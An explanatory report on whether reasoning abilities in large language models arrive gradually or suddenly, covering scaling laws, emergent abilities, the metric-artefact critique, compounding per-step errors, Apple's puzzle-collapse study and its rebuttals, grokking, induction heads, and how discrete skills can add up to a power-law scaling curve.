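# Does AI Reasoning Arrive Gradually or Suddenly? The Evidence and What It Means for Policy

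## What it means for reasoning to arrive gradually or suddenly

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now solve many problems that need several dependent steps, from arithmetic word problems to mathematical proofs. Researchers call this reasoning and judge it by whether the result is right. Models in 2019 could solve almost none of these problems. Since about 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether models improved in small, regular steps that a careful observer could have extrapolated or in jumps that nobody foresaw. The answer matters to governments and AI companies because many of their safety rules assume that somebody will notice a dangerous ability before it has fully arrived.

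### Language models and how researchers measure them

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that start out random. Developers train it on a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Nobody programs in grammar or multiplication. In an explainer, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the finished model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

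A language model can perform tasks such as translation by predicting the next word. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani give the example of a user who types "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and lets the model continue. The text the user types is called a prompt, and a prompt that also contains a few solved examples is called a few-shot prompt.

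The basic measure of how well a model has learned is its loss. Researchers take text that the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model. Perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to about 2.1, but the earlier model could hold a fluent conversation, while the later one produced new results on open problems in mathematics.

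Loss falls very regularly as developers use larger models, more data and more computation. An empirical formula for this is a scaling law. In a simple form,

loss = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where C is the amount of training computation, L₀ is the error that no model could remove (text is never fully predictable), and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor. Laws of this type have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and they let a company estimate the loss of a model before paying for it.

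A company can predict far less confidently which tasks the model will be able to do. Training on text alone produces a base model. Developers then draw out its abilities by prompting, or by further training such as reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts with good outcomes. They test these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, such as GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Models can score higher on such problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

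### Emergent abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. Any one skill is a tiny part of what the loss averages over, so it can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly.

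In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most researchers still use this definition. They add that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that scores typically stay close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above it. CSET fairly objects that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the argument needs both. By that definition alone, the skills that professional basketball players lacked at age five would count as emergent, though there is nothing mysterious about them.

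Two of the examples from 2022 concern reasoning. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² training operations, and Google's LaMDA only at about 10²³. The second example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model for intermediate steps. It gave no advantage over asking for the answer alone until models reached about 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Above that size it helped a great deal, and Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that large models prompted this way solved 57% of GSM8K problems. The ability to benefit from working in steps, which appeared with scale here, is closer to reasoning than correct arithmetic is.

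Wei and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into the thresholds. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Better data or a better design may explain that, so we can learn little about an ability from the scale at which it first appears in one family of models. Wei and colleagues also warned that scoring only the final answer can make gradual improvement look sudden.

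All these models are now old, and the benchmarks of the GPT-3 period were nearly saturated by the time of GPT-4. The figures are now of historical interest because the argument started from them.

The word "emergence" has also caused some confusion. Physicists and complexity scientists had used it for decades to mean that a system has reorganised itself so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. For example, the laws of fluids predict a flow without tracking single molecules. This kind of emergence need not be abrupt. In the literature on language models, the word usually means only that a benchmark score jumped or that somebody was surprised.

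### What goes on the horizontal axis

Wei and colleagues plotted performance against model scale, with each point a separate, fully trained model. This is one of at least four ways to draw the curve, and a claim that progress is smooth or sharp means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

Researchers can also test copies of a single model, called checkpoints, saved at different points in its training. The horizontal axis is then the number of training steps.

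Charts in the press mostly plot the best score available at each date. These scores reflect larger models, better data and new training methods together, so a smooth rise over time is a separate matter from a smooth rise with model size. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The leading score rose along a nearly straight line until 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the slope roughly doubled without a jump in the score itself. It then followed another nearly straight line. When the scores are split by company, OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025.

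The fourth possibility is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The trained model stays the same but gets longer to work. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1, its first reasoning model, did steadily better as it computed for longer. Earlier, doubling the search per move in the Go program AlphaGo Zero had added about as much playing strength as doubling its size and training. This approach has limits, though, because small models gained nothing from writing out more steps in the chain-of-thought results.

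The same skill can appear suddenly when plotted against training steps and gradually when plotted against model size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of small open models whose training checkpoints are public. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting values. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after seeing a sequence of tokens that ends in 9, then the same sequence again as far as 8, the model should predict 9. In a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very small for thousands of steps and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump differed between runs, and some of the smaller models never learned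 the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Each run therefore shows a sudden jump during training, while the average time of learning changes gradually with model size. Copying a sequence is far from reasoning, and these models are tiny, but the contrast doesn't depend on the task being easy.

Commercial models give a rougher example. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the base models of GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025) had about the same loss, yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that base-model loss changed little for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then fell steeply. Reasoning models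 appeared during those years, so someone tracking only loss would have seen little progress.

### Three things "sudden" can mean

In early 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke of a "very significant jump" in AI reasoning, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The safety report also cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every seven months, a very regular pace. Both descriptions can be true, because people who call progress sudden may mean that it is fast, that nobody predicted it, or that its effects on the world come all at once. Any of these can be true without the others.

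How steep a curve looks depends partly on how many models are on the graph. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the climb from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition rests on two models whose sizes differ thirteenfold. An ordinary S-shaped (logistic) curve through those two points would put a model of 50 billion parameters at about 39%, but no such model exists to check this. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plots many more models on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, and the jumps became smooth, steep S-curves. The researchers could often use models that scored barely above guessing to forecast where the curve would steepen, so a steep rise can still be predictable.

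Whether an ability is predicted depends on the forecasters as much as on the model. GPT-3 failed at a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM, which kept the general design of GPT-3 and had 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. Experts can also fail to forecast abilities when the loss behaves exactly as expected. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki writes that he does not know what they will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that it is hard to predict which abilities a model of a given size will develop, and that it may be impossible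 to predict every ability language models could ever develop, because there may be no end to the list.

AI's effects on the world don't follow the same schedule as its benchmark scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Much depends on where and how people deploy it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. His comparison of growth rates at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, a short period for a claim about a trend, so his evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than his evidence that it exists.

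Usefulness may also jump while the underlying skill improves gradually, because a model that can almost do a task is, as CSET observes, not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. A new technique can make an existing model suddenly more useful too. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, raised scores on mathematical tasks without any further training. In mathematics, the delay between ability and effect has been very short, perhaps because a proof is useful as soon as it exists. Pachocki says solutions to long-standing questions began arriving one after another once OpenAI had switched to the model with a loss of 0.76.

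### The main positions

Three views dominate the debate. The first, which a Stanford group put forward in 2023, is that the jumps are products of measurement and disappear when the scoring gives partial credit. The second is that at least some jumps are real changes in what a model has learned. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) defend this view in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* with cases in which the jump remains under finer scoring. The third is that progress is steady overall but uneven across domains, which is close to what Ganguli and colleagues meant by their comparison with the weather.

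The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text from October, presents both emergence and the Stanford critique and treats the question as contested. The US House Science Committee was therefore too quick to write that statistical analysis had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues, who had themselves raised the scoring problem.

Some of the disagreement may also come from training only one model at each size. Berti and colleagues describe experiments from 2026 in which researchers trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. Near the critical size, the copies split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had failed, with few in between, even when researchers used a continuous score. But the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Someone who trains one model at each size, as companies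 do with their largest, sees only one of these outcomes per size, so whether the resulting curve looks like a jump is partly luck.

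## How scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many jumps come from how ability is measured. They noticed that nearly every published example of an emergent ability came from a scoring rule that gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Under such a rule, they argued, scores can stay near zero for several model sizes and then rise sharply, even if the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size.

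### Why all-or-nothing scores rise late

Suppose a task takes L steps, which might be the digits of a sum or the moves in a puzzle. The model gets each step right with the same probability p, and a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on up to

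P(all L steps right) = p^L

For a task of 50 steps this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right on average, out of 50 | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 95% |

The number of steps the model gets right rises gradually from 45 to almost 50, while its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from almost zero to almost one. Most of the gain in whole-answer accuracy comes late. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error rate and adds fewer than 8 percentage points to the final score, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 also halves the error rate but adds more than 20.

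The same formula gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. At 99% reliability per step that is 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so the tasks AI systems can complete may lengthen quickly while reliability per step improves by fractions of a percentage point.

The formula connects to scaling laws through the loss. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so p = e^(−loss), and an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability e^(−L × loss). Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that loss falls as a power law with model size, and the resulting curves look much like the published jumps. For comparison they used token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct the model's answer. It averages about L × (1 − p), so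 it falls as smoothly as the error rate.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump without any chain of steps. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1, while the Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and that probability, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. But the score on a whole benchmark jumps only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

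### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped abruptly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually.

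They then surveyed BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks with 39 preferred metrics. Using a numerical measure of how abruptly scores rise, they found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Google's LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly on some tasks under multiple-choice grading, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

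Counting the metrics under which jumps appear gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because the count ignores how many tasks use each metric. If most BIG-bench tasks use multiple-choice grade or exact match, most jumps will appear under those two metrics whether or not the jumps are real. Rescoring LaMDA gives better evidence because it keeps the model and the task the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also reasonably argue that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few steep curves should appear by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough to expect a few steep curves.

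As far as the group knew, no one had reported sudden jumps in image models, so the group tried to produce some. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images whose error fell below a cutoff they had picked, a sharp jump appeared. Networks that read handwritten characters also seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying a whole set correctly. A metric can therefore create a jump, but these experiments alone don't show which jumps in language models came about this way.

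In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his two co-researchers are more cautious in their paper, where they write that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages and that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their evidence supports the more cautious claim.

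### Too few questions and too few models

Even exact-match scores can improve steadily if the test has enough questions. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero, so a graph of the scores can look flat even though the model has some ability. With 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 50 right. To detect such low success rates, Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions, and every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, then scored above chance. Accuracy also fell by roughly the same factor with each additional digit, as p^L predicts.

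Steady improvement can look like a jump when no models of intermediate size are tested. Imagine a family of models whose error rate per step is 10% at 1 billion parameters and halves with every fourfold increase in size. On a task that requires 50 correct steps, models of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters would score about 0.5%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. A company that trained only the 1, 4 and 256 billion versions would publish a graph with two low scores followed by a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues faced such a gap with GPT-3, because they could use no version between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

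### When steps depend on each other

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the independence assumption is false and that they use it as an approximation. How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model gets 98% of steps right on average in a 50-step task, the formula gives it a 36% chance of getting them all right. With the same average, it would succeed 98% of the time if 2% of its attempts were wrong at every step and the rest were perfect, but it would never succeed if the same single step went wrong on every attempt.

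The formula also does not hold for a model that corrects its own mistakes. If the model fixes nine errors in ten, an error rate of 2% per step becomes 0.2%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. This may explain part of the advantage of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often go back over earlier steps.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles (reordering items into a target arrangement) at a depth of 10 steps, 34% at 30 and under 10% beyond 50. If its error rate per step had stayed constant, 78% at 10 steps would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. The actual scores fell faster, so the model probably became less reliable per step as solutions got longer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and we can infer little from this result about how far today's models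 get.

### Apple's collapsing puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a much more public dispute about a sudden collapse in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer count as wrong.

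The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

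The formula explains a good part of the Hanoi result. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks, which implies that it got each of the 255 moves right 99.3% of the time. The same reliability would give a success rate of 43% at seven disks, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per puzzle size, so a model this reliable would have about a 43% chance of scoring zero at nine disks. A model's score can therefore drop from fair to near zero within two disks with no change in its reliability per move. The estimate is rough because it comes from one score on a small number of attempts.

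Other results in the paper fit less well. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which would be unlikely at a constant error rate. On River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, it typically failed at about the fourth move of an 11-move solution. So p varies a lot from puzzle to puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web and the models had seen few of them in training.

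In a later version of the paper, they argued that randomness was not the main cause. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, R1 still collapsed, at eight disks rather than nine. This test is weaker than it looks because Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks. At temperature zero, the model should therefore give practically the same answer every time and score about 0% or 100%. A model that succeeds on 18.2% of random attempts would most likely score 0%. Removing the randomness also leaves any consistent mistakes in place.

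In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that some models stopped listing moves on purpose, writing remarks such as "to avoid making this too long". The reply credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen also applied the formula to tokens and found that 99.99% accuracy per token gives less than a 37% chance of a perfect 10,000-token answer. He reports that models were very accurate when he asked them for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

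The limit on output length does not explain the collapse. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the models had room to solve Hanoi puzzles of 12 or 13 disks, and most of them failed before nine. His objection about River Crossing is much stronger. That puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the models usually failed on River Crossing with only three pairs.

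In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so solution length clearly wasn't what made the puzzle hard. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. We would expect this from p^L, because working in stages shortens each answer without reducing the number of moves that must all be right.

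*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a sceptic's commentary in Communications of the ACM, concedes that many people also fail this puzzle at eight disks, but adds that we built computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. It is reasonable to demand that reliability of a product, but it is a poor test of whether a model can reason, since a person who makes a mistake on move 140 has usually understood the puzzle.

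### Newer models on the same puzzles

The most direct way past the collapse has been to correct errors as they happen. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. They called the model separately for each move, gave it the strategy and the current position, and kept sampling answers until one led by three votes. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which they found were more often wrong.

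With one error in 1,000 moves and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. With voting, if errors are independent, the formula implies that a wrong answer gets three votes ahead of the right one only about once in a billion moves, so the whole task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Voting therefore cuts the error rate per move by a factor of a million with no change to the underlying model. The experiment tested only execution, because Meyerson and colleagues had written the strategy into every prompt.

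Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a line by sliding or jumping. The models almost never got most moves wrong. On a few positions in the larger puzzles, however, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 erred more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the error. These positions differed from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models work out eight moves ahead and pooled the forecasts made from neighbouring positions, which fixed many of these errors. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 pieces a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts, whereas models in Apple's tests had collapsed at 24 moves.

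Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found no such progress in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and accuracy again dropped abruptly past a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a model that truly followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that matched patterns would collapse. But their own analysis of Tower of Hanoi uses p^L, which produces an abrupt fall from a small, constant error rate, so an abrupt fall can't show which kind of model is being tested. Their table also lists sizes for closed models whose makers have not published them, which is a reason to treat the preprint with some care.

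On other planning problems, some newer models do very well unaided and others still need help. *PlanBench* is a set of tasks such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries, some with the names of objects and actions disguised. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash averages about 75% unaided on four sets of these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash about 97%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does much worse alone than with the paper's proposed planning method, which raises its score to 100% on three of the sets and above 90% on the fourth.

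### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

An all-or-nothing score is the right one for people who need the whole answer to be correct, such as those running payroll, where a single wrong salary is a failure. For them, a sudden rise in that score is a real rise in usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have a threshold. Their argument is therefore more about how predictable a jump is than about whether it matters.

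Predicting a jump is harder than explaining it afterwards. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and in 2020 nobody had used token edit distance to forecast GPT-3's arithmetic. To turn p^L into a forecast, a researcher must choose the right measure in advance, know how many steps the task has, know whether errors cluster, and guess how fast p will improve. Choosing a measure is easy for addition, because each sum has one correct string of digits. It is harder for theorems, which have many valid proofs. A proof that matches 95% of a textbook proof's tokens may be worthless, while a correct proof by another route may match very few. Giving partial credit for reasoning requires someone to divide the problem into steps and grade them. It can also reward the wrong skill, as when a model that cannot carry still gets the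 last digit of a sum right.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over metrics misses the point because a network's abilities arise from the interaction of many simple parts, as in other complex systems. He may be right, but abilities that arise this way can still improve smoothly, so his argument doesn't settle whether jumps are real. Quanta Magazine quoted other scientists who thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and some jumps still appear under continuous scoring.

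Exact-match scoring made GPT-3's improvement at three-digit addition look steeper, but the model was also learning addition much faster than it was learning to predict text in general. Its score rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions. If the answers have four digits and the formula holds, accuracy per digit rose from about 53% to about 95%, which is already a large change. The average loss per digit fell about elevenfold while the model's size grew thirteenfold, and the elevenfold drop is the same for any number of digits. Loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly as models grow.

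## How separate skills are learned as a model's prediction error falls

A single skill, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, can improve abruptly without a sudden change in the overall loss. It is less obvious how the combined effect of many such skills can be as regular as a scaling law. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks, where they can watch a single skill develop.

### Inside one training run

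The extreme case is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models, on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. In one experiment the network saw half of the answers for division modulo 97 and had to work out the rest. Within 1,000 training steps it had memorised nearly all the answers it saw. It did hardly better than guessing on the others until about step 100,000, so a test at step 50,000 would have suggested that it could only memorise. Its accuracy on the unseen answers then climbed, and was close to perfect after almost a million steps.

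Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the wait, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and reconstructed from its parameters the method it had learned. The network treats each number as an angle. For a few whole numbers k it converts the inputs a and b into sines and cosines, using w = 2πk/113, and combines them with a school identity:

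cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. Adding 113 to a + b leaves the score unchanged, so the formula handles the wrap-around automatically. With a single k, the right answer's neighbours on the circle score almost as well, but using several values of k makes the right answer stand out.

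Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at each point in training. They removed everything from the network except the few frequencies the method uses, then checked how well what remained predicted the answers. By that measure, the network began to improve soon after it had memorised its examples, at about step 1,400, and kept improving for thousands of steps while its answers to unseen sums stayed bad. Those answers improved suddenly only between about steps 9,400 and 14,000. Training included a penalty on large parameter values, and in this final phase the penalty removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

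So the ability grew gradually even though the test score jumped. This is encouraging for predicting new abilities, but the researchers could build their measure only because they already had a fully trained network to analyze. Grokking in this form also depends on training a network on the same small table thousands of times. Language models train on most of their text about once, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often language models change this abruptly.

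Induction heads are better evidence, because they form in ordinary language models. An attention head is a component that lets the network fetch information from earlier tokens when processing the current one. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, the head raises the probability of "Okafor" the next time the text reaches "Mrs". This takes two heads in successive layers. The first labels every token with the token before it, and the second finds the label that matches the current token.

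Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. To measure how well a model uses what it has already read, they compared its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15. It grew to about 0.4 within a short window, then stayed near that value for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the total loss. Models with a single layer, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump. In small models, disabling the heads weakened the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided.

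Baherwani and colleagues trained Pythia models on a repeated-sequence task, which is the task an induction head performs, and the jump came at a different step in each run. Some of this variation is due to chance. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one ten-billionth altered the trained network as much as a completely new set of starting parameters did.

### Abrupt changes that the average hides

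The induction-head bump is unusual because it is visible in the average loss. Suppose the loss on each of a thousand examples drops from 3 to 1 in a single step, but at a different step for each example. The average loss then falls by 0.002 at a time and looks like a smooth slope.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that real training is full of sudden drops in loss. They tracked the loss on each example, split every change by the direction in which the parameters were moving, and grouped the examples whose loss fell together. In a small network learning addition, some groups matched recognisable skills such as carrying a digit. A model trained on ordinary English also produced groups with a clear common theme. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes the same pattern and adds that the loss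 on an example can also rise suddenly when a model forgets something it had learned. Loss curves for the whole data set often show neither kind of change.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in a very small model (3.6 million parameters) that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They counted correct and incorrect words in its output and tracked word length and variety. These measures shifted together early in training, at a point where the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong present their measures as continuous, and so not open to the objection that all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps. That is doubtful for the word counts, because a five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are. A model whose accuracy per letter rises from 70% to 90% goes from getting 17%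 of such words right to 59%. The paper takes the term "phase transition" from physics, where it means a change such as water turning to vapour, but reports other theorists' warning that the term is a metaphor when applied to neural networks.

The study of such changes is now an established part of interpretability, the field that examines what goes on inside networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cover how to detect transitions, which internal signs precede them and why they happen. They list forecasting a model's behaviour as a possible use for safety. They think it is unclear whether today's methods are good enough for the most serious failures, and worry that larger models will develop reasoning "that we cannot yet trace".

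### How whole skills can add up to a scaling law

Many small jumps at scattered times give a smooth curve, but a scaling law is a particular smooth curve, a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason for that in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text draws on a very large number of separate skills, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. It learns the most useful skills first, meaning those that help with the most tokens. The usefulness of skills falls off as a power law, so the share of tokens that call for the skill in position k is proportional to k^−(α+1). If a network has learned the first n skills, its loss is then roughly

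loss = L₀ + A · n^(−α)

where L₀ is the error that no model can remove and A is a constant. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the size of the network, this is a scaling law.

Suppose, for illustration, that a share 1/(k × (k + 1)) of all tokens requires the skill in position k. Half of the tokens then require the first skill, a sixth the second and a twelfth the third, and all the shares add up to one. Suppose also that each token adds one unit of removable loss until the model learns the skill that token requires. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the removable loss left is exactly 1/(n + 1).

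| Skills learned | Removable loss remaining | Share of tokens that need the newest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |

On logarithmic axes, the remaining loss falls along an almost straight line, yet the model learns skill 999 all at once. On the tokens that need this skill, the extra loss drops from one to zero, while the total loss falls by about a millionth. The same drop in loss also requires more new skills later in the curve. Reducing the removable loss from about 0.11 to 0.10 takes one new skill, while reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 takes fifty.

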